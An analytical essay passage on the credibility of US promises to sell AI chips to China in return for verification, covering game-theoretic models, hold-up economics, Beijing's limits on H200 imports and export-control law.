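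The American record suggests a lower figure. If the rough estimate of a 39% chance of withdrawal each year applied here, *s* would be 61%, *d* would be about 0.58, and the future would be worth roughly $6.9 billion. This is partly circular, because the 39% includes withdrawals that the government then in office chose to make. But officials face the same circularity. If they expect their successors to cancel the deal, they have less reason to keep it themselves, and the buyer, who can work this out, has less reason to sign.

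An election lowers *d* because the winners may value the deal differently and because those who leave office stop collecting its benefits. In the example, even at *d* = 0.9, a government has to count six years of future benefits before they outweigh the gain from revoking. An American presidential term lasts four years. Trump's ends in January 2029, so a president who cared only about his own time in office would now count about two more yearly benefits, together worth $8.55 billion. Most presidents care about their party and country after they leave, but probably not enough to give those later years full weight.

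The buyer can react before the election. Kydland and Prescott point out that a change of administration immediately changes people's expectations of policy, and therefore their behaviour. A buyer might slow its disclosures as soon as a hostile candidate led the polls, which would reduce *b* for the president still in office.

### If computing power becomes more valuable

So far *g* has stayed at $20 billion, but political scientists have long worried about bargains in which it would change. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) summarises the argument of James Fearon (1995) and Robert Powell (2006) that a deal that would itself cause a large shift in power is unenforceable, because the side that comes out stronger can't commit to leaving the terms alone.

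Trade, like territory, can shift power between countries. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) gives the example of Hawaii, which signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876. Its sugar industry came to depend on American importers, and when the agreement came up for renewal, Washington used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A country that has built its data centres around American chips could face similar demands.

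AI adds another reason for *g* to grow. If a given amount of computing power does more for an economy or an army each year, taking it away does more damage. Suppose *g* rises by 50% a year, from $20 billion to $30 billion, $45 billion and then $67.5 billion, while *b* stays at $5 billion and *d* at 0.9. After three years, the gain from revoking exceeds the $45 billion that future cooperation is worth, so the supplier would do best to wait until then. But a buyer who expects this will stop cooperating before the third year, which leaves the supplier with no future benefits to protect in the second year, so it revokes then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal fails at the start, even though future cooperation seemed worth more than twice the gain from revoking at signing.

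AI did advance quickly in 2026, and the appetite for chips was far larger than the supply Washington allowed. In November the United States also began to control chips that Chinese companies only rent, which suggests that it puts a higher value on denying them computing power than it did a year earlier. (It may have been reacting to a scandal instead, so this is weak evidence.)

Stronger AI need not make *g* outgrow *b*, because knowing what a rival is doing with its data centres also becomes more useful. If both grow at the same rate, the promise holds at least as well as before. The chips on offer also lose value as better ones appear, which helps to explain why Washington came to allow the H200. A supplier that keeps offering the same chip may therefore achieve less each year by cutting it off, but its temptation to do so grows if it keeps offering better chips.

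### Making restraint believable

The same problem arises when one state threatens another. A threat works only if the target believes that complying will stop the punishment, and Pauly argues that American threats often fail because the target doesn't believe this. By the counts he cites, they have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time. He describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a threat believable, such as recruiting allies or passing sanctions laws, also make the punishment harder to call off.

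Because the export controls on China are already in force, offering chips is closer to ending a punishment than to giving a reward. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly expects relief from sanctions to be harder to promise than restraint in using force, because a government has to act to lift sanctions but can avoid a war by not attacking.

He studied four attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes, in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, using archives, interviews and recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. Concessions tended to follow closely when assurances became more believable, and less closely when threats did. Iran is a partial exception because it cut back its weapons work in 2003 under the threat created by the invasion of Iraq, without any assurance, though it moved some of the programme underground.

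One obstacle he found was that coercers tied several demands to the same punishment. South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving way on nuclear weapons if sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. In September 2023, Iran released five American detainees, and $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue was moved to Qatar for Iran to use. Hamas attacked Israel before Iran had used any of the money, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze it again, even though Iran had done what the exchange required. A chip buyer could likewise pass every inspection and still lose its supply in a dispute over rare earths.

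Targets also fear people in the other government who can punish them independently of those negotiating the deal. The Reagan administration tried to keep the nuclear issue with South Africa separate from apartheid until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions. A chip deal would also have to survive Congress and the departments that disagreed over Megaspeed.

The obstacle most relevant to verification is the target's fear of what a concession will reveal. Iraq tailored its concessions to what it thought its opponents already knew. Saddam eventually told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Pauly suggests that the coercer show the target how much it already knows, as the United States and Britain did with Libya. This would help only a little with chips, because the supplier wants verification in order to learn what it doesn't know. American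 officials could still show Beijing their current list of its data centres, at some risk to their sources, so that Beijing would know which disclosures would tell them nothing new.

Four cases are too few to establish how often assurance decides the outcome, and all four targets were much weaker than China. An experiment by Cebul and colleagues isolates the effect better, though in a more artificial setting. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise on an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied which of the two countries had the stronger forces in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had made further demands.

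Respondents who read that China had kept its word trusted its assurances about a third of a point more on a five-point scale and were about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Chinese military superiority made its threats more believable and its assurances less so. A reputation for restraint had no measurable effect on the credibility of the threat. This is encouraging for a chip supplier because it suggests Washington could keep its promises without looking weak.

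The experiment measured what ordinary Americans think of China, whereas a chip deal would depend on what Chinese officials think of the United States. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction, though perhaps more or less strongly. Knowing whether China had kept its earlier agreement also explained only about 2% of the variation in how much respondents trusted it.

Trade data give some support to the idea that strength makes promises of restraint harder to believe. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines 45 decisions to use economic pressure. In 36 of them, a state started the dispute, and in 32 of those 36, that state was the less dependent of the two. Very unequal relationships accounted for 71% of the episodes, but only 31% of all pairs of countries. However, neither the United States nor China concentrated its pressure on the partners over which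 its advantage was greatest, and both have an advantage over nearly all their partners.

### What a dominant supplier gains by limiting itself

A dominant state might do better by giving up some of its power if that power scares buyers away. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) develop this argument with a formal model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. One powerful country controls a service that others can replace only with a domestic substitute. Their main example is international finance. The other governments move first and decide how much to tax or subsidise the powerful country's service and the domestic substitute. The powerful country then tells every foreign firm to pay or lose access.

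A firm accepts if *V* − *T* ≥ *V*°, where *V* is what its business is worth with access, *T* is the payment and *V*° is what the business is worth without access. The powerful country therefore asks for the whole difference. If *V* is 100 and *V*° is 70, it takes 30 and leaves the firm with 70, the same as without access. The firm breaks even, but the foreign government is worse off, because its home-grown service improves with use and loses customers to the imported one. The government's best response is to keep the imported service out and subsidise its own, and when all governments do this, the powerful country collects nothing.

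Now suppose the powerful country could bind itself to take only a small share of *V*, say a tenth. It would collect 10, the firm would keep 90, and foreign governments would let their firms use the service. Clayton and colleagues prove that, with very many foreign countries, committing to a small enough share leaves the powerful country better off than making no commitment, and the others gain as well.

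Beijing's limits on H200 imports closely resemble the predicted response, and Washington's 25% share of sales brings in nothing if the sales don't happen. A companion paper, *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), helps explain why Beijing held back chips that its companies wanted. When a private firm decides whether to give in to a foreign power, it gives less weight than its government would to what happens if every firm gives in. Washington may therefore win Alibaba's agreement but not Beijing's.

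The model is less help with how to make the commitment. Clayton and colleagues assume that the powerful country can bind itself and ask what it would gain. They mention bodies such as the World Trade Organization as a possible means, but they don't explain why the country would keep obeying one. They also suspect that both Washington and Beijing now feel less bound by the old rules. They prove the result in a simple version with fixed prices and identical foreign countries, where the powerful country cares only about income. Washington wants its share of the revenue, but it also wants China to have less computing power, so some officials there would welcome a Chinese ban on American chips.

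Their analysis of market share is relevant to how fast *g* might grow. A supplier's power over a buyer rises steeply as its control of an input approaches 100%, so supplying 95% gives it much more power than supplying 85%. Even a modest increase in Huawei's output could therefore remove much of what Washington would gain by cutting China off. That would make Washington's promise easier to believe, although Beijing would need the chips less by then.

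### Who would hold a breach against the supplier

Even if the deal alone isn't worth keeping, breaking it might cost the supplier *c* in its dealings with everyone else. The supplier then keeps its promise if *d·b*/(1 − *d*) + *c* ≥ *g*, so at *d* = 0.6, *c* has to be at least $12.5 billion. Cebul and colleagues note that a good reputation can reassure a buyer who is unsure what the supplier wants, but that if the buyer knows the supplier would profit from revoking, reputation helps only if losing it would cost the supplier enough to outweigh that profit.

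Other governments would notice if the chip shipments stopped, but few could tell whether the supplier or the buyer was at fault. Inspection results would probably be secret, and the supplier could accuse the buyer of cheating or cite national security, as the United States has done each time it tightened its controls. A Gulf government might also conclude that the United States breaks promises only to its rivals, and keep buying. Other rivals of the United States would have the most reason to expect the same treatment, but they buy few American chips.

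Voters might not punish a breach either. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus, formally models assurances as a way to avoid wars that would otherwise happen. According to Cebul and colleagues, the model relies on leaders being punished at home for breaking public promises. A president who stopped selling AI chips to China could well gain support, at least until Nvidia's shareholders or an angry Beijing made the consequences felt.

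A commentary in Manara Magazine (2026) argues that the value of any later American assurance collapsed when the United States abandoned its nuclear agreement with Iran. "Collapsed" looks too strong, because Iran had signed that agreement in 2015 despite seeing what happened to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and saw American and British aircraft help to overthrow its government eight years later. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* reports that North Korea's party newspaper cited Libya's case in 2018. Before signing, Iran did insist that the Americans separate the nuclear sanctions from those imposed for other reasons, so the memory of Libya may have made a deal harder to reach without ruling one out. The Trump administration reimposed the sanctions anyway in 2018.

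A new president made that reversal, and it isn't obvious who should be blamed when that happens. Research that Cebul and colleagues cite finds that reputations attach more to leaders when leaders dominate the policy, though a reputation can outlast an administration. Trump dominates policy on chip sales to China, since he personally announced the H200 decision and haggled over the government's share. If buyers blame him rather than the United States, his successor starts with a cleaner record but also inherits less of any trust Trump has earned. Bismarck's reputation for restraint calmed Germany's neighbours for a couple of decades, until his successors undermined it.

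A president about to leave office has little reason to fear being blamed for a broken promise. If other states blame the president, he won't be there to deal with them, and if they blame the United States, the next administration faces the consequences. Reputation matters most to a leader who expects many more years in office or expects an ally to take over. To restrain other leaders, the supplier would have to lose something as soon as it broke its promise, such as a bond posted in advance.

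## What the buyer risks by accepting

A bond would help because the buyer has already handed over the list of its data centres and built its software around the supplier's chips by the time the supplier decides whether to keep its promise. Economists have studied this problem, known as hold-up, since the 1970s. They found that it does harm even when nobody breaks a promise, because a buyer that sees the danger invests less or stays away.

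### How hold-up works

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates the problem with a printing press. A printer installs it for one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The printer breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs $4,000. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day if moved, and the only other publisher who could use it where it stands would pay $3,500. The first publisher can now claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just above $3,500. The printer does best to accept, at a loss of almost $2,000 a day. Without the second publisher, the loss could reach $3,000 a day.

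The printer can do the same to the publisher by inventing breakdowns and asking for more money, because a newspaper can't miss a day. Klein and colleagues think this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can tolerate delays, generally don't. AI developers racing to release the next model are more like newspapers than book publishers.

Fear of hold-up is expensive even if hold-up never happens. Klein and colleagues expect firms to keep standby facilities that would otherwise be wasteful, hold larger stocks, and avoid equipment that ties them to one partner. They remark in a footnote that the lesson for private investment in politically unstable countries is painfully obvious. The same lesson seems to apply to buyers who depend on revocable US export licences, though Klein and colleagues presumably didn't have the United States in mind.

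Williamson (2009) argues in *Transaction Cost Economics* that all complex contracts have gaps, however well written, because nobody can foresee everything, and that partners stop cooperating when something unexpected raises the stakes. Buying works well for generic goods, but the more the two sides' investments depend on each other, the stronger the case for making the thing yourself. Oliver Hart gave UBS the example of a coal mine. Any of several power companies could build a plant beside it, but once one has done so, that company and the mine's owner are stuck with each other.

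Hart, with Sanford Grossman in 1986 and John Moore in 1990, added that when a contract doesn't cover a situation, whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it. A chip buyer owns the chips it has received, but the US government decides whether to allow each later sale, and Nvidia controls much of the software that keeps the chips useful. The buyer would therefore have little say over most matters the contract didn't cover.

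Grout (1984), in *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts*, worked out how much investment suffers. A firm buys equipment and then bargains over wages with a union, which takes a share β of what the two gain by carrying on together. If the equipment costs *p* and would resell for *v*, the firm invests as though it cost

*p* + (*p* − *v*)·β/(1 − β)

If the union takes half, the firm therefore treats equipment that costs 100 and resells for 40 as if it cost 160. Roberts explains in a later paper that this is because the firm has already paid for the equipment when bargaining starts, so the workers don't have to bear any of the cost. In a chip deal, the buyer is like the firm and the supplier is like the union. Grout also finds that beyond a certain point, more bargaining power leaves the union worse off, much as Clayton and colleagues found for a dominant state.

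The same thing can happen between countries. *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade* (McLaren 1997) models a small country whose investors expect free trade with a large one and put their money into export industries. By the time the two governments negotiate, the small country already depends on the large one, and it can end up worse off than if everyone had expected a trade war, or even than if it had not traded at all. If the countries differ enough, the ordinary gains from trade outweigh this loss. A reply, *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment*, finds that the small country can still do better than with no trade if it specialises only partly. China is the weaker side in advanced chips, though not a small country, and its version of partial specialisation would be to buy some American chips while keeping Huawei in business.

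### What a chip buyer can't get back

The buyer's list of data centres, owners and tenants could help the supplier target its next restriction, until the list goes out of date. The November 2026 rule would have been easier to write and enforce for a government that already knew which Chinese companies rented which servers.

Software is slow to replace. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and their models, training tools and daily routines all depend on it. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), which retells a report in the South China Morning Post, cites one researcher's rough estimate that moving to Huawei's chips could add at least 50% to a project's time and expense, though the figure must vary a lot between projects. A developer that accepts American chips for five years puts off the switch and will probably have more software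 to convert later.

Delayed investment in domestic chips may be the largest loss, and it is certainly the hardest to measure. Chipmakers learn by making chips, and orders pay for the next design. But imports take orders from Huawei only when Huawei could have filled them. By one industry estimate Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei in 2026, and Huawei acknowledged in September that it couldn't meet domestic demand, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips*. So Huawei is probably losing few sales to imports for now. The damage would come later, if investors who expected years of American supply decided not to fund new Chinese factories, or if developers never learned Huawei's software.

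Finally, the functions that let an outsider check the chips can outlast the deal. If the supplier stops selling, the chips it has already delivered will still contain them, and the buyer may not be able to remove them without breaking the chips or losing access to updates.

### When access is worth the cost

The example can now take in the buyer's side. Suppose access to the chips is worth $10 billion a year to the buyer after it has paid for them, the discount factor is again 0.9, and the unrecoverable cost of joining is $30 billion, all of it at the start. These figures are as invented as the supplier's. If access were certain to last, it would be worth

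10/(1 − 0.9) = 100

or $100 billion, including the first year. Now let *h* be the yearly revocation risk. The buyer gets the first year's benefit, and each later year arrives only if the deal has survived, so access is worth

10/(1 − 0.9(1 − *h*))

| Revocation risk per year | Value of access, $ billion | After the unrecoverable cost, $ billion | Largest share the buyer could lose and still break even |
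| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | +70 | 70% |
| 5% | 69 | +39 | 56.5% |
| 10% | 52.6 | +22.6 | 43% |
| 20% | 35.7 | +5.7 | 16% |
| 39% | 22.2 | −7.8 | None |
| 50% | 18.2 | −11.8 | None |

Even a 5% risk removes almost a third of the value. The buyer should refuse once *h* passes about 26%. The rough estimate from the American record was 39%, so a buyer that relied on it would refuse, but the range around that estimate also includes acceptable risks.

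The last column of the table covers a supplier that keeps selling but reopens the terms. If access is otherwise secure, the buyer can give up as much as 70% of the $100 billion and still recover its $30 billion. If it expects to lose more, it will refuse to sign. Grout's formula gives the same limit. With nothing to resell and a supplier that takes 70%, a cost of $30 billion counts as 30/0.3, or $100 billion, which is all that access is worth. Yet once the buyer has spent the $30 billion, it would rather give up 90% than lose the chips, and the supplier knows this. Washington's 15% and 25% shares of Nvidia's revenue are mainly useful here as evidence that it does reopen terms. They can't be compared directly with the 70% limit, because they are shares of sales rather than of the buyer's benefit, and Nvidia may have absorbed part of them.

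The dangers of revocation and new demands add up. With a 10% risk of revocation, accepting leaves the buyer worse off than refusing if it loses more than 43% to new demands.

The formula understates the risk the buyer can accept because it assumes the buyer has nothing after a revocation, when delivered chips keep working. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute said in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to twelve months. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making China look able to withstand a loss of chip supplies. If the delivered chips are worth half a year's benefit to the buyer when access ends, the highest risk it can accept rises from 26% to about 31%. A full year's benefit raises it to about 39%, the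 same as the estimate from the record.

Lowering the buyer's unrecoverable cost would help more. If the buyer stood to lose only $15 billion, it could accept a yearly revocation risk of up to 63%. Asking for less disclosure at the start, or letting the buyer keep two sets of software, may therefore do more to make an offer acceptable than trying to improve the supplier's reputation.

### A check that could become a switch

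All this assumes that delivered chips keep working. On 31 July 2025, less than three weeks after Washington said that H20 sales could resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, meaning hidden ways to get into a chip or control it. The regulator asked about tracking, positioning and remote shutdown, according to DigiconAsia's *China scoffs at America's surprise offer to offloading downgraded AI tech* (2025), which draws on reporting by CNN. It pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, so a proposal for verification had become a reason to distrust chips that didn't have those functions.

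Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a company blog post on 5 August that Nvidia's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have any. He argued that hackers would eventually find and exploit such a function. He also rejected the comparison with features that let owners locate or wipe their phones, because the owners choose to use those features and control them.

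Reber was answering American lawmakers as much as Chinese regulators. His argument about hackers is a good one, but it is less useful to a buyer weighing a verification deal, because he described the chips of 2025 and the buyer has to worry about what Nvidia might do under a later law or a secret order. The buyer also can't easily confirm his denial that the chips have back doors, since failing to find one in a chip with tens of billions of transistors doesn't prove that none exists.

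The step from checking to disabling is also fairly short. A chip that can prove where it is must hold a secret key and answer signals from outside, and its built-in software normally accepts only updates that the manufacturer has signed. To turn the check into a switch, the manufacturer could sign an update that makes the chip stop whenever a check fails. A buyer could disconnect its data centre to keep the update out, but the chips would then fail verification, and the supplier would have grounds to end the deal. Disconnecting wouldn't help at all against a chip that stops unless fresh permission arrives. (Designs in which both governments hold part of the key are meant to deal with this.)

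In the example, a switch would take away the value of the leftover chips and bring the highest acceptable risk back down to 26%. That limit could fall further if the deal covered all the buyer's computing power, because verification software would then go on chips the buyer already owned, and a supplier with a switch could turn those off too. If that cost the buyer an extra $10 billion when the deal ended, the buyer should refuse the deal at any risk above about 19%. A buyer that only suspects a switch still has to make some allowance for it, so the supplier can lose a deal even if its chips have no switch.

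### Approved chips that Beijing held back

China's handling of approved American chips since 2025 is the closest we have to a test of how it would respond to an offer of chips in return for verification. In August 2025, after Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials and state media warned companies about the security of American chips and the leverage they would give Washington in future disputes. Some in the industry dismissed the H20 as a downgraded product. Nvidia sold very few H20s that autumn.

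The H200 was a better chip, and Beijing restricted purchases of it by different means. Every purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten companies to buy the H200, but almost no chips had arrived.

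In July Beijing considered easing its ban on H200s, Zafar (2026) reported in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*. It would let in 200,000 of the chips, less than half of what companies had requested, for buyers including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't meet their needs. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* saw this as a compromise that would ease a temporary shortage of chips for training the most advanced models while domestic chipmakers caught up.

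By the middle of August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, although Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run them. Washington had approved almost 880,000 chips in all. Beijing had considered admitting 200,000, and the two companies known to have received any had about 20,000 between them.

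In September the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy a different Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500, which some executives expected to fall outside the American controls. ByteDance wanted about a million, according to *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Nvidia complained that American companies faced outdated export controls at home and "China's own limits" on imports.

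Meanwhile, Li (2026), in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, reported in July that Chinese companies were moving more of their spending to domestic chip suppliers. Some of this shift was voluntary, but Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, cites market sources who say Beijing directly pressured the largest AI companies to buy more local chips. In June, Huawei and China Mobile's Hubei branch tested a system built on Huawei chips on a live telephone network. The system ran a trained model on long inputs, a task that also suits the H200.

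China still used American chips, often without buying them legally. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that they supply about two-thirds of the AI computing power available to China, with 18% of the total coming from legal purchases, 22% from smuggling and 23% from leased data centres abroad. According to EconoTimes, the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had helped companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years.

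### Distrust or industrial policy

Beijing may have held back the H200 because it didn't trust the supply to last, or because it wanted the sales to go to Huawei. The reason matters to a supplier because distrust means a high *h*, which a more believable promise would lower. If the reason was industrial policy, the unrecoverable cost is high, since the government counts every year of delay for its own chipmakers as a loss. If Beijing puts that cost at $100 billion instead of $30 billion, access isn't worth having even when *h* is zero, and Beijing wouldn't sign even if Washington bound itself completely.

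Chinese experts usually cite distrust. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that the United States always wants to tighten its controls and "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". The American record on the H20 supports his claim, but anyone in his position would say the same whatever Beijing's real motive was.

Beijing's actions in 2026 fit industrial policy better than fear of a supply cutoff. It relaxed its limits in July and September, when companies were short of computing power, although US policy had become no more dependable. Companies also had to explain on a form why they couldn't use a Chinese chip, which would be an odd requirement if Beijing were mainly worried about losing access to American ones.

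The uses Beijing has favoured for American chips also suggest that fear of being cut off isn't guiding its choices. A government with that fear should keep the chips out of training, where thousands of them must work together for months and switching is hardest. It should worry less about using them to run finished models, because Chinese chips can already take over many of those tasks. Beijing has done roughly the reverse. According to Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, as summarised by EconoTimes, it secures Nvidia chips for training and largely reserves the home market for Huawei and for running models. Smith wants Washington to close China's remaining routes to the chips, so his account may be slanted, but the analysts in Feng's article also mention training as the reason for the easing.

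Distrust of supply doesn't easily explain Beijing's preference for chips outside the mainland, because Washington can reach a chip in a Malaysian data centre much more easily than one in Shanghai, as the November rule showed. The reported help with smuggling is also hard to reconcile with a serious fear of back doors, at least in current chips. It is consistent with wanting a supply that Washington can't revoke, and smuggled chips also arrive without inspectors.

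Still, the two explanations can't be fully separated, because a country that fears hold-up has good reason to start an industrial policy. Williamson's theory predicts that a buyer will make its own when it depends too heavily on one partner, and Huawei resembles the standby facility that Klein and colleagues describe. Years of American controls surely made self-sufficiency more urgent for Beijing, even if they don't explain how many H200s it admitted in a particular month. A policy that began in distrust also gains supporters who would keep it even if the distrust ended. Huawei wants American chips kept out so that Chinese software companies buy its own, and it would still want that if Washington became more reliable.

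Better evidence of why Beijing limits imports may come when Huawei can make more chips than its customers order. Beijing could then import more if it had feared being cut off, since it would have Huawei's chips to fall back on, but it would import less if it were protecting Huawei, since each American chip would take a sale from Huawei. Washington could find out sooner by offering a small batch of chips with a promise of compensation if it stopped deliveries. If Beijing admitted no more of those than of ordinary H200s, distrust of the supply was probably not what limited its imports.

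## Binding the supplier through its own law

A promise to supply chips or to compensate the buyer is only as credible as the law behind it. The United States could write either promise into a statute, which a president must obey until Congress changes it. Under current export law, however, the executive can withdraw permission to export at almost any moment. The chip bills that Congress was preparing to pass in December 2026 would give the government more ways to stop sales to China without requiring it to allow any.

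### The power to revoke a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 through its Export Administration Regulations. Section 750.8 of the regulations, *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, makes every export licence subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice".

The power used to be narrower: an older version of the same section, *Revocation or suspension of licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed revocation without notice only if a violation had happened or was about to happen. BIS removed that condition sometime before 2018. In its notice of the change, *Export Administration Regulations*, BIS explained that the government should also be able to stop licensed exports in which it later acquires an interest, "including a foreign policy interest". The old wording is close to what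 a buyer in a verification deal would ask for. BIS could restore it with a new regulation, but a later official could remove it again in the same way.

BIS can also stop a sale without revoking a licence. An official can inform a single company that one of its products now needs a licence, by telephone if necessary, as long as a letter follows within two working days. Nvidia learned of the H20 restriction from such a letter in April 2025, and the government had no duty to tell Nvidia's Chinese customers.

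BIS can restrict everyone by issuing a rule that takes effect the day it appears. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most agencies must first publish a draft and invite comments, then defend the final rule if someone sues. Section 4821 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure*, exempts nearly everything BIS does under the 2018 Act from those duties. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption, the only one among the major export control statutes according to the National Academies. But the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that Congress also wanted public comment on new controls under the 1979 Act where practicable.

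Penalties are the main exception to the exemption. A company that BIS accuses of breaking the rules can get a hearing, and in 2010 Judge Griffith held that Micei, a firm that Commerce had sanctioned under the older law, should take its challenge to a district court. A company that has broken no rule but loses its licence can't ask a court to find the decision arbitrary. It can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute, but judges defer heavily to the agency. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, argued that BIS had exceeded its statutory powers by blacklisting it, and lost its appeal for an interim order in 2022.

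### One order from application to delivery

Suppose a Chinese company orders 10,000 H200s, worth about $300 million at the rough price of $30,000 each. Under the rules in force in early December 2026, the order could fail at any of these stages:

| Stage | What can stop the order | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Refusal, or a long disagreement between departments | BIS with Defense, State and Energy |
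| Licence granted, chips not yet ready | Revocation, a letter to Nvidia, a new rule | BIS |
| Chips ready in Taiwan | A decision not to ship | Nvidia |
| Passage through the United States | A failed check, a higher tariff | The tester, the president |
| On the way to China | An order to return or unload the shipment | BIS |
| Arrival | Refusal of import approval | Chinese planners and customs |
| Chips in use | Loss of updates, spare parts or permission to move the chips | BIS |

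At the application stage, BIS considers the product, its intended use, the reliability of each party and whatever intelligence it has. All of these can change after approval, which is one reason an export can still be stopped later. Under *Temporary denials* in the eCFR, the electronic edition of the federal regulations, BIS can also issue a temporary order that cuts a company off from American goods if it believes a violation is imminent. The order can last 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

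The eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* makes licence exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a licence, as revocable as licences themselves, so using one doesn't protect a buyer from revocation. The buyer is safest once the chips are in its own building, though it still depends on Nvidia's updates.

### When contracts had protection

Congress has previously limited the power to restrict exports. After two embargoes hurt American sellers, it adopted a rule called contract sanctity, which bars new export restrictions from stopping deliveries already under contract.

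On 4 January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter blocked about 17 million of the 25 million tonnes of grain the Soviet Union expected to buy. He let the other 8 million through because a 1975 agreement committed the United States to selling that amount. Other exporters, above all Argentina, replaced much of the blocked grain. President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981. That December, in response to martial law in Poland, he barred American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to the companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European firms using American technology, including for contracts they had already signed. The British and French governments told their firms to deliver anyway. The United States cut several of those firms off from American goods, but Reagan lifted the sanctions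 in November.

Congress first gave this kind of protection to farm exports, in a law it passed in December 1982 and Reagan signed the next month. The law still forbids the president to stop farm exports under contracts made before he announces the restriction, provided that delivery is due within 270 days. It doesn't apply if Congress has declared war or if the president has declared a national emergency, which he can do without Congress.

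The 1985 amendment to the Export Administration Act applied a similar rule to other goods, with a narrower exception. It protected existing contracts and licences already issued. To override it, the president had to certify to Congress that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to the strategic interest of the United States, that stopping the exports would help remedy the situation, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat.

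However, the amendment covered only controls imposed for foreign policy reasons. National security controls came under a separate section of the Act, and American chip controls rest mainly on national security. The president could also avoid the rule by using a different law. In January 1986, six months after the amendment, Reagan imposed an embargo on Libya under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which has no contract sanctity rule.

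The 1979 Act lapsed for the last time in 2001, and the 2018 Act repealed most of what was left of it. The 2018 Act contains no contract sanctity rule. BIS often gives a grace period to shipments already on their way, such as the 30 days in its November 2026 rule, but it does so by choice.

The old rule wouldn't have protected the H20 contracts in 2025, because the government gave a security reason for stopping them. A version that covered security controls would have protected at least part of the $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia couldn't deliver that quarter. It would have done nothing for a customer still negotiating, and a buyer planning five years of purchases would need to sign for all five at the start to be covered.

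Both protections came about because American voters and companies had lost sales. Nvidia has lost sales too and has the money to lobby, which is somewhat encouraging. But it may have a harder time than farmers did, because farmers live in many congressional districts and few people in Washington thought of grain as a weapon.

### The chip bills of 2026

The bills Congress was considering in December 2026 would restrain the executive in the other direction. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, giving congressional leaders the last approval they needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as the first time he had signalled support for them.

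Negotiators expected to release the final text of this year's defence bill within days. Lawmakers attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But this year the House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and the Senate failed to open debate on its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Provisions can also be dropped late, as Lawfare recounts of the GAIN AI Act, an earlier chip measure that passed the Senate but was left out of the final bill.

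The AI OVERWATCH Act is the most important of the three for a buyer. In April, six senators introduced the Senate text of the bill that Lawfare analysed (U.S. Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

 It would require BIS to send each proposed licence for an advanced chip to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in late summer. With the licence, BIS would have to certify that:

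- there are verifiable and enforceable means of ensuring that the customer has not supported, does not support and will not support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities
- the sale won't harm the American defence industry, including the supply of chips to American customers
- the sale won't harm the American lead over China in total installed computing power
- the sale won't harm national security

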